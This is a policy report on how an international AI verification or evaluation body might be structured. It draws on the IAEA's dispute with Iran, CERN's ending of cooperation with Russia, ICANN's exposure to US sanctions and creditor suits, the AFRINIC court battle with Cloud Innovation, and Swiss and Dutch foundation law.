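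Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Grossi answers that access is "Iran's legal obligation", in the words of Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

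Grossi is right about the law, since a state cannot escape a treaty by passing a statute. Iran's argument is stronger as an explanation of its conduct than as a legal defence. A bombed site can be dangerous to visit, and a government at war has reason to fear that reporting where it keeps its uranium will help the other side choose targets. By November 2025, Iran had withheld such reports for more than five months, according to the *U.S. Statement*. A country that expected an attack on its data centres might refuse to tell an AI verification body where they are for the same reason.

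### CERN's members ended cooperation with Russia

CERN's member states decided to end cooperation with Russia. Neither host state, France or Switzerland, could have imposed this alone, because each had one of the 23 votes in the Council. Russia was an observer and took part in CERN's work under a cooperation agreement. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and announced that it would let the agreement expire. Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

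Because of the Council's decision, about 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost access to the site, unless they had found a post elsewhere. Under the host countries' immigration rules, they also lost any French or Swiss residence permit that depended on their work there.

CERN's Council kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, a treaty organisation in Dubna, near Moscow. Ukraine objected because the institute is in Russia, which pays most of its budget. Supporters of the compromise wanted to keep some scientific contact and Russian expertise on the experiments. The agreement allowed physicists at the institute to continue working with CERN, although their colleagues at Moscow universities could not.

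A joint AI laboratory could face the same choice about a country whose researchers had built part of its systems. Its treaty should say what majority is needed to end a partnership, and how long the departing researchers would keep access so they can hand over their work.

### What can an AI verification body's rules prevent?

Voting rules can protect the head of the organisation from a determined minority. The table applies several possible rules to the vote on Bustani, using the OPCW's 145 members and the 98 that voted or abstained.

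| Rule for dismissal | Votes needed | Result with 48 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast, ignoring abstentions (the actual rule) | 37 | Dismissed |
| Majority of members present, counting abstentions | 50 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of members present, counting abstentions | 66 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 | Stays |

Some of the 43 abstainers might have voted for dismissal if abstentions had counted in Bustani's favour, so the last column is only a rough guide. A high threshold also protects a head who should be removed. An AI verification body could require two-thirds of all members to dismiss its head, but lower the threshold if an independent panel finds grave misconduct. WAICO's Council decides by two-thirds of members present and voting, a rule similar to the one used in the session that removed Bustani.

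The default outcome when no majority forms also matters. Under the chemical weapons convention, a member can request a short-notice inspection of another member, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That takes 31 of 41 votes, more than any one government could normally collect in that time. But no member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another member can hurt the accuser politically and provoke an accusation in return. An AI agreement could avoid the need for accusations by selecting some data centres for inspection at random.

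Voting rules cannot make a country admit inspectors. The IAEA's board has passed resolutions on Iran with large majorities, but inspectors are still waiting for access. An AI agreement can at least set a deadline after which the body must report that it can no longer verify a country's compliance, so that governments friendly to that country cannot delay the announcement.

A clause protecting staff independence does not by itself keep the head of an organisation in office. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the director-general and the inspectors to seek or receive instructions from any government. The tribunal cited this clause when it treated Bustani as an international civil servant, which helped him win compensation fifteen months after he lost his job. To keep a head in office, a treaty would have to require the tribunal to hear the case before the dismissal takes effect. A single,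 non-renewable term would also help, because a head who hopes for re-election has a reason to please the largest financial contributors.

Such a clause cannot remove indirect pressure on inspectors. Many of the people able to inspect an AI data centre will come from a few companies and government institutes and may want to return there, which could influence their reports even if nobody instructs them. The body could pair inspectors from rival countries and record dissenting opinions, but it would still need enough qualified people from each country.

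Diversified funding limits the damage when a member stops paying. If no member paid more than a tenth of the budget, the body could lose its largest contributor and keep at least nine-tenths of its income. Such a cap would probably be hard to achieve. At the IAEA, where dues follow the size of members' economies, two countries pay 45 percent. The cap would shift much of that cost to governments with few large data centres of their own.

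A reserve may be more realistic. If the largest member pays a quarter of the budget, a reserve of half a year's spending could cover its unpaid dues for two years. Under a rule like the IAEA's, the member would by then be close to losing its vote. A shorter limit on arrears would put pressure on the member sooner, but might also push it to leave.

Voluntary contributions would bring in more funders, but APLN warns that they can give donors disproportionate influence over an agency's priorities. The verification body should accept them only for its general budget. Otherwise a government could pay for extra inspections of a rival's data centres but not of its own.

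## What have California and US law meant for ICANN?

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers, has duties worldwide but none of the immunities of CERN or the IAEA, because it is a non-profit corporation under Californian law. People can sue it in California, and it must follow US sanctions law like any other American company. The main drawback so far has been that it needs permission from the US Treasury to serve people in some countries. Creditors have also tried, unsuccessfully, to take three countries' internet domains from it through the courts in Washington.

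### What ICANN does

Every device on the internet has an IP address, a string of numbers that works much like a telephone number (US appeals judge Henderson in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2016). People type names such as example.ir instead, and the domain name system finds the matching number. The last part of the name is the top-level domain, which can be generic, like .com, or stand for a country, like .ir for Iran.

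A computer with no stored information about Iranian websites starts by querying one of thirteen root servers. These all hold the same file, the root zone, which gives the location of every top-level domain. The root server directs the computer to the server for .ir, which provides the location of example.ir. If someone deleted .ir from the root zone, Iranian websites would keep running, but most people could no longer reach them by name.

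ICANN decides who runs each top-level domain. Before it accepts a new manager for a country's domain, it checks that the manager is competent and that the local government does not object. It also accredits registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, and gives blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries, including AFRINIC in Africa.

### Why it is in California

Until 1998 a few researchers and companies ran the domain name system under loose federal supervision. The most important of them, Jon Postel, worked at the University of Southern California. The Clinton administration wanted a private organisation based in the United States to take over, rather than an intergovernmental one. ICANN's founders incorporated it in California in September 1998.

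The US Department of Commerce kept a role under a contract with ICANN. ICANN recommended each change to the root zone, the department authorised it, and Verisign, the American company that runs .com, edited the file. The US government called its role "largely symbolic", since it only checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and avoided technical errors. Other governments were more concerned, because the US could still refuse a change.

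In 2007, a committee advising ICANN's president encouraged the board to explore becoming a private international organisation, though still one based in the United States. In 2009, ICANN settled the question for several years by promising, in an agreement with the Department of Commerce called the Affirmation of Commitments, to remain a non-profit headquartered in the country.

The US Commerce Department announced in 2014 that it would give up its role, and its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. No US official approves changes to the root zone any more. But ICANN is still a Californian corporation, and its members postponed most of the argument about that until after the handover.

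### Licences for people in sanctioned countries

US sanctions on a whole country can cover its residents, whatever they have done. If a web company in Tehran wants to become an accredited registrar, ICANN needs an OFAC licence before it can sign the contract, even if the company isn't on a sanctions list. ICANN's *Annex 4.1* (2018), the final report of the volunteer group on jurisdiction, notes that ICANN had applied for and received such licences. But ICANN was not obliged to apply. When it invited applications for new top-level domains in 2012, applicants from sanctioned countries apparently waited a long time and never heard whether ICANN had asked OFAC for a licence.

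The group made four recommendations on sanctions, with mixed results.

| What the group recommended | What ICANN did |
|---|---|
| Promise to seek a licence for any qualified registrar from a sanctioned country | Added the promise to its application form in February 2022 |
| Make the same promise to applicants for new top-level domains | Declared the recommendation superseded in March 2023 |
| Tell registrars abroad that a contract with ICANN does not by itself bind them to US sanctions | Published a vaguer notice in October 2023 |
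| Seek a general licence from OFAC | Does not seem to have obtained one |

The promise to registrars is quite firm: according to ICANN's *Work Stream 2 Recommendation 4.1.1*, the form now says that ICANN "commits to seek such licenses", although OFAC may refuse. Applicants for top-level domains have no such assurance. ICANN's *Work Stream 2 (WS2) Recommendation 4.1.2* explains that a later policy process replaced the group's proposal, and the planning document for that process left the promise out. For the 2026 application round, ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* returns to the old wording, "under no obligation" to seek a licence. It is hard to see why a company in Tehran should get a better promise for selling domain names than for running a top-level domain.

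A general licence would have made most of these individual requests unnecessary. It could have covered contracts with registrars and domain managers, and travel grants for people attending ICANN's meetings. But a general licence is a regulation, so ICANN would have had to persuade the Treasury to write one. The group expected this to take a lot of time and money, and asked ICANN to study the costs first. The 2026 guidebook still describes licences that ICANN requests case by case, which suggests ICANN has no general licence for new top-level domains.

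Some companies also applied American rules that did not bind them. The group found two registrars, Gesloten in Curaçao and Olipso in Turkey, whose customer contracts excluded people in sanctioned countries because of OFAC. Both had apparently copied the contract from elsewhere, since both set deadlines in Mumbai time. Other registrars may have believed a contract with ICANN brought them under US sanctions law.

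ICANN declined to tell them plainly that it did not. According to ICANN's *Work Stream 2 (WS2) Recommendation 4.1.3*, it argued that such a notice could be meaningless because a registrar might be subject to similar rules in its own country. That argument is weak, because the group had asked for a narrower statement about the effect of the ICANN contract, which would be true whatever other laws applied. On its website, ICANN now says only that a contract based on US law may not suit a registrar that does no business in the US.

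A licence for ICANN would not bind the companies that sell domain names either. Some Iranian websites have lost their .com names because of holds at GoDaddy, a large American registrar, and have moved to .ir addresses, as CircleID's *Iranian Websites Lose .com Domains as GoDaddy Registrar Holds Emerge* reports. The legal basis for the holds is unclear.

### The creditors who wanted .ir

In June 2014, victims of terrorist attacks and their relatives served ICANN with writs of attachment, which are orders to seize property to pay a judgment. American courts had awarded them about $1.8 billion in seven cases against Iran, Syria and North Korea. Some had already tried and failed to seize North Korean bank transfers and supposedly Iranian antiquities in American museums. Now they wanted the domains .ir, .sy and .kp and the IP addresses that supported them. They planned to sell or license the right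 to run the domains, since whoever runs .ir can charge for every name registered under it.

ICANN replied that the domains were not property, that the three governments did not own them, and that it could not transfer them on its own. The trial court ruled for ICANN on a narrower ground, holding that District of Columbia law does not let creditors seize a country's domain because such a domain exists only through the services of the people who run it.

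The appeals court upheld the result in August 2016 for a different reason. Henderson, writing for the court, assumed without deciding that the domains were property and that the governments had some stake in them. Three of the seven judgments could not be enforced against the domains because the plaintiffs' lawyers had not raised the right arguments in time. The other four were covered by a law that lets victims seize the property of a state that sponsors terrorism. That law also allows a court to protect the interests of others who would be affected, and the court decided that handing over the domains would harm those interests.

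Its reasoning depends on how the root zone works. An American court can order ICANN to point .ir to a new server, but the list of names registered under .ir is on computers in Iran, where the court has no power. Someone looking for example.ir would reach the creditors' server, which might have no record of it. ICANN would also have to skip its usual checks on the new manager. Worst of all, other countries might stop trusting ICANN and set up a rival root zone, so the same address could lead to different websites in different countries.

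The US government filed a brief supporting ICANN, warning that a seizure would be "devastating for ICANN" and that much of the internet community might abandon it. The government pointed out that nothing technical stops someone abroad from publishing another root zone. The brief surely helped, but ICANN cannot count on getting another, since the US government changed sides in the UNRWA litigation after a new president took office.

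No appeals court in the case has decided whether a country's domain is property, or whether that country's government owns it. To argue that it is both, the plaintiffs could point to Tuvalu, a Pacific island state that earned millions of dollars by letting a company run .tv. They lost their claim to the IP addresses because they barely argued it. They also raised two other legal routes to seizure too late. Those routes do not expressly allow the court to protect third parties, but Henderson thought they would require a stronger claim to ownership.

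Henderson also suggested that the creditors might have needed to bring the US government into the case, presumably because it still authorised changes to the root zone. The government stopped authorising those changes two months later, which has weakened this argument for ICANN.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia. He argued that Russia was using the internet to spread propaganda and attack Ukrainian computers.

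ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. He wrote that ICANN had to remain neutral, had no power to impose sanctions, and could not disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative under its policies. Removing .ru would also have cut off ordinary Russians and the independent websites they read, though many of those sites could have moved to other domains.

ICANN's refusal of Ukraine's request is good evidence that it can resist a foreign government with a sympathetic cause, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to pressure from the US government. Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and the US was not demanding the same thing. In April 2022 OFAC issued a general licence for internet communications with Russia, which covered domain name registration. If OFAC had instead forbidden Americans to provide services to .ru, ICANN's neutrality would not have exempted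 it from the ban.

In an earlier case, in 2005, ICANN was about to approve .xxx, a top-level domain for pornography, when the US Department of Commerce asked it to wait because of thousands of complaints. ICANN delayed the decision and then rejected the domain. Several other governments had also objected, so the department's request may not have been decisive. An independent panel found in 2010 that ICANN had broken its own rules, and .xxx went live the following year.

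### Brazil's case for immunity

The group on jurisdiction began work in August 2016, and its report needed only "consensus", which allowed a small minority to disagree. Brazil objected, in a dissent published as ICANN's *Annex 4.2* (2018), that the United States could interfere with a worldwide service in ways no other government could. It wanted ICANN to obtain partial immunity from US jurisdiction.

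Brazil complained that the recommendations did not go far enough, but it did not ask ICANN to leave California. According to Digital Watch's *Jurisdiction issues in focus at ICANN60*, it accepted that the headquarters would stay in the United States and did not object to the substance of the recommendations. Milton Mueller, an American professor in the group, had made the same observation in *Jurisdiction Subgroup. Draft Report. Statement of Brazil. Annex* (2017), an email exchange.

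Brazil argued that a general licence from OFAC would deal with one known problem, but that Congress could pass a new law at any time. It gave the example of the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which tightened the US embargo on Cuba. In 2017, Russia also called OFAC sanctions a potential risk to the stability of the internet, according to Digital Watch's *GAC meeting to discuss CCWG accountability WS2 matters*.

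Brazil could point to two precedents for giving immunity to a private organisation. The International Committee of the Red Cross is an association under Swiss law but has immunity through an agreement with Switzerland. The International Fertilizer Development Center is an American non-profit, and a presidential order in 1977 seems to have given it immunity under the International Organizations Immunities Act. ICANN could likewise have immunity for its work on domains and addresses, while American courts kept jurisdiction over matters such as employment disputes and workplace safety.

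People who valued California law mainly feared an ICANN that nobody could control. When US oversight ended, a new association called the Empowered Community took over some of the supervision. Its members represent domain businesses, national domain managers, address registries, internet users and governments. It can remove ICANN's directors, reject ICANN's budget and block changes to ICANN's most important bylaws. It exists under California law and could ask a California court to enforce its rights if the board ignored it. The state's attorney general also supervises non-profits and intervened in the attempted sale of the .org registry.

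Brazil responded to this objection by proposing new complaints procedures outside the control of any one government, so that people could still hold ICANN liable. This answer is least convincing for the decisions that matter most. Suppose ICANN breached its bylaws by giving a country's domain to an unsuitable manager. People would want to challenge that decision in court, but it is part of the core work Brazil wanted to protect from American judges. They could win before an independent panel and still be unable to make ICANN comply.

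The kind of immunity Brazil suggested would also leave ICANN dependent on the President, who can withdraw it. It might not help much with sanctions either, because even if OFAC could no longer punish ICANN, ICANN's American employees, its banks and Verisign would still have to obey the sanctions rules. Brazil was right that a licence is a fragile remedy, but to get what it wanted, it would probably have needed an act of Congress with an explicit exemption from sanctions.

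The group never settled the question of immunity. ICANN's draft of 27 February 2018 acknowledged that talks about "limited, partial, relative or tailored immunity" had reached no conclusion, and suggested continuing them elsewhere. The final version, from March, makes substantially the same recommendations on sanctions. Brazil's representative, Thiago Jardim, had asked for the report to name the other countries that supported further talks, particularly on immunity. In an email to the group, Greg (2018), in *Jurisdiction Subgroup Revised Draft Report for Submission to Plenary*, reported that the members had agreed on "no change". The final report says only that "several comments" had echoed the call for further discussion, so readers have to look up the comments to learn who wanted immunity.

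### A Californian evaluator and a sanctioned developer

An AI evaluator incorporated in California would generally need an OFAC licence to sign a testing contract with a developer in Iran. The developer might well have replaced the model by the time OFAC answered. The evaluator could at least promise, as ICANN promises registrars, to apply for a licence for any developer that is not itself on a sanctions list. A general licence for safety testing would be better, ideally requested before a particular model becomes controversial.

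However, few advanced models come from Iran, Cuba or North Korea. The problem would be more serious if OFAC put a large Chinese developer on its blocking list. ICANN generally does not apply for a licence to serve anyone on that list, and an evaluator with the same policy could not work with a company whose models millions of people use. The evaluator could probably still download and test models the developer had already published, because US sanctions law largely exempts published information, but it would need legal advice before accepting any help from the developer.

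Storing a model that belongs to a sanctioned government would also be risky for the evaluator. Creditors like those in the Weinstein case could ask an American court to seize the copy, and the arguments that protected .ir would help much less, because someone might buy the weights, the evaluator could easily hand them over, and the seizure would not disrupt anyone's website. Testing the model on the developer's own servers would avoid this risk, but the evaluator would then have to trust that the developer had connected it to the right model.

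## How did a court dispute paralyse Africa's internet address registry?

AFRINIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Africa, is an ordinary company under the law of Mauritius. In 2021 it tried to take back about six million addresses from one of its members, Cloud Innovation, which responded with dozens of court filings. In response to one of them, a court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for twelve weeks. AFRINIC was later left without a chief executive or a working board, and a court put it in receivership in September 2023. Its members elected a new board two years later, but the receiver was still in office in November 2026, and the court has yet to decide whether to dissolve the company.

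### A continental registry under company law

The five regional internet registries get blocks of IP addresses from ICANN and distribute them to network operators. Each registry keeps a public record of which network holds which addresses, because data can go to the wrong place if two networks use the same address. The registries are private non-profits that grew out of the engineering community, and their members are the network operators.

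African engineers met in Cotonou, Benin, in 1998 to plan an African registry so they could stop depending on registries elsewhere. *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, traces the organisation from that meeting to its accreditation by ICANN in 2005. Its founders registered it in Mauritius as a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, only members who promise to contribute a set amount if it fails. Mauritius probably appealed to them because it was politically stable and used to hosting international businesses.

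No treaty covers AFRINIC, and it has no immunity from lawsuits or the enforcement of judgments. It serves all of Africa, but a Mauritian judge can treat it like any other local company.

### The dispute over six million addresses

IPv4, the older kind of IP address, allows only about 3.7 billion usable addresses, and the world has run short of them. Networks that need more have to buy them from networks with some to spare. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reported in 2021 that the price had risen from about $8 per address in 2017 to $30. Between 2015 and early 2017, AFRINIC, Africa's registry, was the only registry with a large unused stock, which it gave out for small fees.

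Cloud Innovation is a Seychelles company controlled by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. It received 6,291,456 of these addresses in four blocks, the first in July 2013, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. It paid AFRINIC about $10,000 a year and leased the addresses to customers, most of them apparently in China, for $2 to $3 each. If it leased them all, it would earn $12.6 million to $18.9 million a year. At 2021 prices, the addresses were worth about $190 million.

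In 2019 the anti-spam activist Ron Guilmette exposed an AFRINIC employee who had altered the registry's records to gain control of addresses worth, by his estimate, over $50 million. AFRINIC dismissed the employee and audited all its records. In June 2020 it told Cloud Innovation that many of the company's addresses were not in use in the countries the company had registered for them. In March 2021 AFRINIC gave the company a month to explain, and claimed the right to end its membership and take back the addresses "in its sole discretion".

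Each side had a reasonable argument about the contract. AFRINIC relied on a clause that lets a member use addresses only for the "need" it described when it applied. Cloud Innovation replied that every internet provider changes how it uses its addresses, and that nobody could run a network if each change needed AFRINIC's approval. It also argued that the rule against use outside Africa covered only addresses issued after March 2017, and its own were older.

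The Internet Governance Project thought AFRINIC might be right about the clause, but noted that the same clause could be used against almost any member. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* has since linked Cloud Innovation to 81 percent of the AFRINIC addresses in use outside the continent. That supports AFRINIC's factual complaint, but no court seems to have decided what the contract allowed, even after more than five years of litigation.

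### Twelve weeks without a bank account

Cloud Innovation first went to court only to keep its addresses. It obtained an injunction in April 2021, but a judge lifted it on 7 July because of a preliminary objection. Cloud Innovation called this a technicality and said it arose partly because a pandemic lockdown had stopped the company from giving its Mauritian lawyers a power of attorney. On 8 July, AFRINIC announced that it was ending the company's membership and would take back the addresses after 90 days.

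Cloud Innovation returned to court within days. *Court Cases*, AFRINIC's own list of the litigation, records that on 15 July the registry promised to leave the addresses alone until the judges had heard an appeal. The company's business was therefore fairly safe for the time being.

Eight days later, Cloud Innovation obtained a freezing order anyway. The order covered up to $50 million in AFRINIC's accounts at two Mauritian banks, more than AFRINIC had, so it blocked all the money in those accounts. Its stated purpose was to secure Cloud Innovation's claim for $1.8 billion in damages, mostly for harm to the company's reputation.

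The judge made the order *ex parte*, after hearing only the applicant. Courts in many countries do this in urgent cases, because a warning would give a dishonest company time to move its money. According to MyBroadband's *Rescue mission for Africa's Internet registry* (2025), Mauritian judges readily grant such orders "at own risk and perils". They do not necessarily weigh the merits first, and the applicant has to pay for the damage if a court later overturns the order. A wealthy applicant can accept that risk, and its opponent cannot pay salaries with compensation it might receive later.

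Cloud Innovation might well have failed the English test for a freezing order, since a registry with a permanent office and members all over Africa was unlikely to dissipate its money. The Mauritian order also seems to have made no exception for ordinary bills, since Cloud Innovation offered to let AFRINIC withdraw $100,000 a month for "vital expenses" when it applied for a smaller freeze of $10 million in October.

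On 26 July AFRINIC asked the court to relax the freeze and failed. In September Cloud Innovation tried to seize all 6.9 million addresses that AFRINIC had not yet given out, and the court refused. On 15 October the court declared the freezing order null and void, and three days later it rejected the smaller order.

The court had eventually corrected its mistake, but the lawsuits continued. AFRINIC lists 59 court matters between June 2020 and October 2023, and Cloud Innovation started 32 of them. Many were appeals, or repeated requests for an order that another judge had just refused, so there were fewer separate disputes than court matters. AFRINIC still had to pay lawyers to answer each matter.

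### How AFRINIC lost its board

AFRINIC's bylaws require at least five directors for a valid board meeting. Members elect directors to three-year terms at the annual meeting. The last annual meeting before the receivership was in June 2022, and the litigation then kept AFRINIC from holding elections. Eddy Kayihura, the chief executive, left on 4 November 2022. One insider told Barhoumi and colleagues that AFRINIC had let his contract expire without a clear transition plan.

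By the receivership hearing in September 2023, four directors remained. They could not legally hold a board meeting, appoint a chief executive or hire a lawyer.

Cloud Innovation's lawsuits were only one cause of the crisis. The same insider thought that gaps in the bylaws and the membership contract had allowed it, and a second interviewee said that some staff were corrupt long before Cloud Innovation was involved. These are anonymous opinions from nine interviews, but the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd* (2024) confirms the problem with the bylaws, which had no workable provision for a year in which the members did not meet.

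### The receivership

On 7 March 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the court to appoint a receiver under section 178 of the Companies Act, which protects members from unfair treatment by their own company. *Receiver restored* (2024), published by Wilberforce Chambers, the London chambers of Cloud Innovation's barrister Nikki Singla, calls this a "shareholder oppression claim". On this view, AFRINIC was trying to expel a member and confiscate its property, and nobody with legal authority was in charge.

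AFRINIC objected that Cloud Innovation was not a member under the Companies Act and had itself caused the situation it complained about. These were serious objections, but AFRINIC's lawyers could not finish arguing them. On 11 September 2023 Singla pointed out that no valid board had hired them. The lawyers produced a board resolution from August 2021 that retained them for all cases against Cloud Innovation, but the judge held that this was not enough and excluded them.

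The next day an AFRINIC manager asked to speak for the staff, and the judge refused because he had no board resolution either. She then appointed the Official Receiver, a state official, to preserve AFRINIC's assets and hold elections within six months. Her order also barred AFRINIC from relocating, merging or accepting a takeover.

Benjamin Eshun, one of the last directors, lodged an appeal on 28 September, which seems to have suspended the receivership for a year. On 15 October 2024 the appeal judges ruled the appeal invalid because Eshun's term had ended ten days before he filed it, and because one director could not have acted without a valid board. They also held that only the chief executive could have instructed the lawyers, and AFRINIC no longer had one. The judges gave the receiver two months to hold the election.

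The judges never decided whether the receivership was justified. AFRINIC could not challenge it without a board, and could get one only through an election that the receiver controlled.

In 2023 the Internet Governance Project welcomed the receivership as an example of the rule of law repairing a private institution. This was a sensible view of the judge's order, which protected the company's assets and let the members choose the directors. But the six-month task took two years, partly because of AFRINIC's own appeal. The Mauritian government later said that the registry had issued no new addresses since November 2024, and new networks that needed addresses had to lease them from brokers such as Cloud Innovation.

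### The annulled election

A second receiver took over in February 2025 and scheduled the vote for June. On 13 June an association of Tanzanian internet providers obtained an *ex parte* order to stop it, because some newer members could not vote. Five days later ICANN went to court to have the nominations committee replaced. One of its concerns was that the companies registry had listed Cloud Innovation as a "registered member", a status normally reserved for AFRINIC's directors, while networks that hold addresses are only "resource members".

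The court dismissed both challenges on 19 June. According to the Internet Governance Project (2025), the judge found that ICANN had no standing to bring its application and was acting unreasonably by delaying the election of a board. This time the court took only six days to hear the other side and lift an *ex parte* order.

The election failed for another reason. On the last day, 23 June, people arrived at the polling place with over 800 powers of attorney, which let them vote on behalf of absent members. AFRINIC has fewer than 2,400 members, and only 177 votes were cast in its 2018 election. *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), by ISPA, the association of South African internet providers, describes a member who came to vote and found someone already voting on its behalf. ISPA says a single party held the powers of attorney but does not name it.

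The receiver annulled the election on 25 June, and the court gave him until 30 September to hold another.

### The petition to dissolve AFRINIC

On 10 July 2025 Cloud Innovation applied to have AFRINIC wound up, meaning that a liquidator would close the company and distribute its assets. It argued that someone would challenge the result of any election, and that a court-supervised handover would protect the networks better than permanent uncertainty. AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025) told members that Cloud Innovation wanted to choose the liquidator.

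Cloud Innovation was right that AFRINIC had been paralysed for years, but its own lawsuits were a large part of the reason. ISPA feared that liquidation would tie up the unused addresses in court and force African networks to lease addresses from brokers.

Eight days later, Prime Minister Navinchandra Ramgoolam made AFRINIC a "declared company", a status that allows the state to investigate a company in the public interest. In the official notice, reproduced in *AfriNIC news* (Woodcock, 2025), Ramgoolam called the way AFRINIC had entered receivership "legally questionable" and complained of serious damage to the country's reputation. ISPA believed the new status would also protect AFRINIC from being wound up during the investigation, but MyBroadband reported that others thought the law suspended only claims over the company's liabilities.

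The Supreme Court stopped the investigation in August with an urgent injunction, according to Fang (2025), writing for btw.media, a site that openly sides with Cloud Innovation. The injunction apparently did not suspend the designation, since AFRINIC wrote in March 2026 that the designation was still in force.

Within two years, different branches of the Mauritian state had endangered AFRINIC and tried to rescue it. The host government had no treaty with AFRINIC setting out how it could help, so it had to use a law written for investigating companies.

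### A new board and a receiver who stayed

The second election, in September 2025, went much better. All voting took place online, and the rules banned powers of attorney. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) reports that all eight candidates endorsed by an association of internet providers won seats.

In October the receiver applied to end his appointment. Cloud Innovation objected and asked the court to invalidate the new directors' appointments. AFRINIC said the litigation had cost it millions of dollars in legal fees by March 2026.

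The court made two orders in AFRINIC's favour on 14 May 2026. The first was an interim order against Cloud Innovation, whose subsidiary Larus had published a claim that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. AFRINIC (2026) says the order confirms its position, though an interim order would not normally settle whether leasing is allowed. The second order let ICANN join the winding-up case as a party, a year after the court had turned ICANN away for lack of standing.

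CircleID, citing an unnamed Mauritian judge and other sources, reports that the court reinstated the winding-up petition after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained his absence, and that a hearing is likely in February 2027.

In October 2026 Cloud Innovation reappeared in the official register as a full member. The company relies on the court's order of 11 June 2025 for the registrar to add it. AFRINIC relies on the ruling eight days later, where the court called the company "simply a resource member". Nkosi (2026) explains in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* that the entry could affect who may vote and appoint directors. The entry also bears on the receivership, because AFRINIC argued in 2023 that a mere resource member could not ask for one.

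AFRINIC has resumed issuing addresses, and on 18 November it held a public meeting in Cape Town on six proposed changes to its rules.

### Would immunity have been fairer?

After the bank freeze, the other registries wrote to the Mauritian government that AFRINIC served a whole continent, but they did not ask for immunity. The owner of Crystal Web, another company in litigation with AFRINIC, later accused the registries of looking for a country that would let them "do as they please". John Curran, who runs the North American registry, replied that they accepted Mauritian law but wanted the courts to apply it "with deliberate care".

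The accusation has some merit. If AFRINIC had had the immunity that CERN has in Switzerland, it could have taken back six million addresses in 2021 without any judge reviewing its reading of the contract. Thousands of Cloud Innovation's customers might have lost their connections. The company's first injunction was a proportionate way to prevent that, and even critics of its later lawsuits thought the company deserved a hearing.

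Immunity from execution alone would have been a better fit. Cloud Innovation could still have sued over its contract and kept its addresses in the meantime, but it could not have frozen the money for salaries. Mauritius would have had to grant this immunity by law or agreement. The immunity would not have prevented the receivership, because that depended on the registry having no board. Some of the experts whom Barhoumi and colleagues interviewed wanted independent arbitration instead of local courts, which would have given both sides an arbitrator who knew how registries work.

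### A developer that sues its evaluator

Suppose an AI evaluation body certifies models for its members, and announces that it will withdraw a developer's certificate because the developer changed its model after the tests. If customers insist on certified models, the developer could lose most of its sales, so it has as much reason to fight as Cloud Innovation had. It might also have a fair point about what the contract meant by a "change". Either way, it can pay for thirty court applications more easily than the evaluator can pay to answer them, and the evaluator could run out of money before a judge considered the tests.

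The evaluator could make this harder by treating developers as customers instead of members, so that developers could not use a members' remedy to ask a court for a receiver. Its bylaws should also keep directors in office until their successors take over and let its lawyers continue to act if the chief executive leaves.

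## Is a foundation or association in Switzerland or the Netherlands safer?

Nobody can buy a Swiss or Dutch foundation, and it has no members who could vote out its board, so it is harder to take over than a company. But courts treat it like any other local organisation. Switzerland can grant immunities to some bodies not created by treaty, as it did for the Global Fund, but not to ordinary non-governmental organisations. In either country, US rules would still affect an AI evaluator through its American employees, cloud providers and developers.

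### Who controls a foundation or an association

Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), only a public authority can change a foundation's purpose. It can do so at the request of the board or the state supervisor, but only if the original purpose has changed so much in meaning or effect that the foundation has "plainly become estranged from the founder's intentions". Founders can also reserve the right to have the purpose changed, but they must wait ten years, and a charitable purpose must stay charitable.

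The table gives the usual rules in both countries. An organisation's own charter can vary some of them.

| Form | Who can change the purpose | Who chooses the board | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss foundation | A public authority | Whoever the charter names, often the existing board | A public authority, if the purpose has become unattainable, unlawful or immoral |
| Swiss association | The members | The members | The members at any time, or a court if the purpose is unlawful or immoral |
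| Dutch foundation | The board, if the charter allows it, or otherwise a court | Whoever the charter names, often the existing board | The board, unless the charter forbids it, or a court if the purpose is achieved or the money has run out |
| Dutch association | The members, by two-thirds of the votes cast | The members | The members, by two-thirds of the votes cast, or in some cases a court |

Under Article 74 of the Swiss Civil Code, no member of an association has to accept a new purpose, so an outvoted member may be able to challenge the decision to change it. Global Law Experts, a legal directory, says a simple majority can change the purpose, which is incomplete.

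If an evaluator set up as an association let AI companies join as voting members, one developer could gain extra votes by having a dozen subsidiaries join before the annual meeting. A foundation avoids this, but if its board chooses its own successors, a badly chosen first board can keep appointing similar people for decades.

A Swiss foundation also has a state supervisor, who checks that it spends its assets on its purpose. Under Article 84 of the Civil Code, creditors, donors, beneficiaries and board members can complain to the supervisor if they have an interest in the foundation being run properly. A developer that has donated to an evaluator could therefore complain about how the board handled an unwelcome test.

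The Netherlands has no general supervisor of this kind. Prosecutors and interested parties can ask a court to dismiss a foundation's directors for neglecting their duties. A foundation or association that runs a business with at least fifty staff can also face an inquiry by the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, the court that suspended the chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

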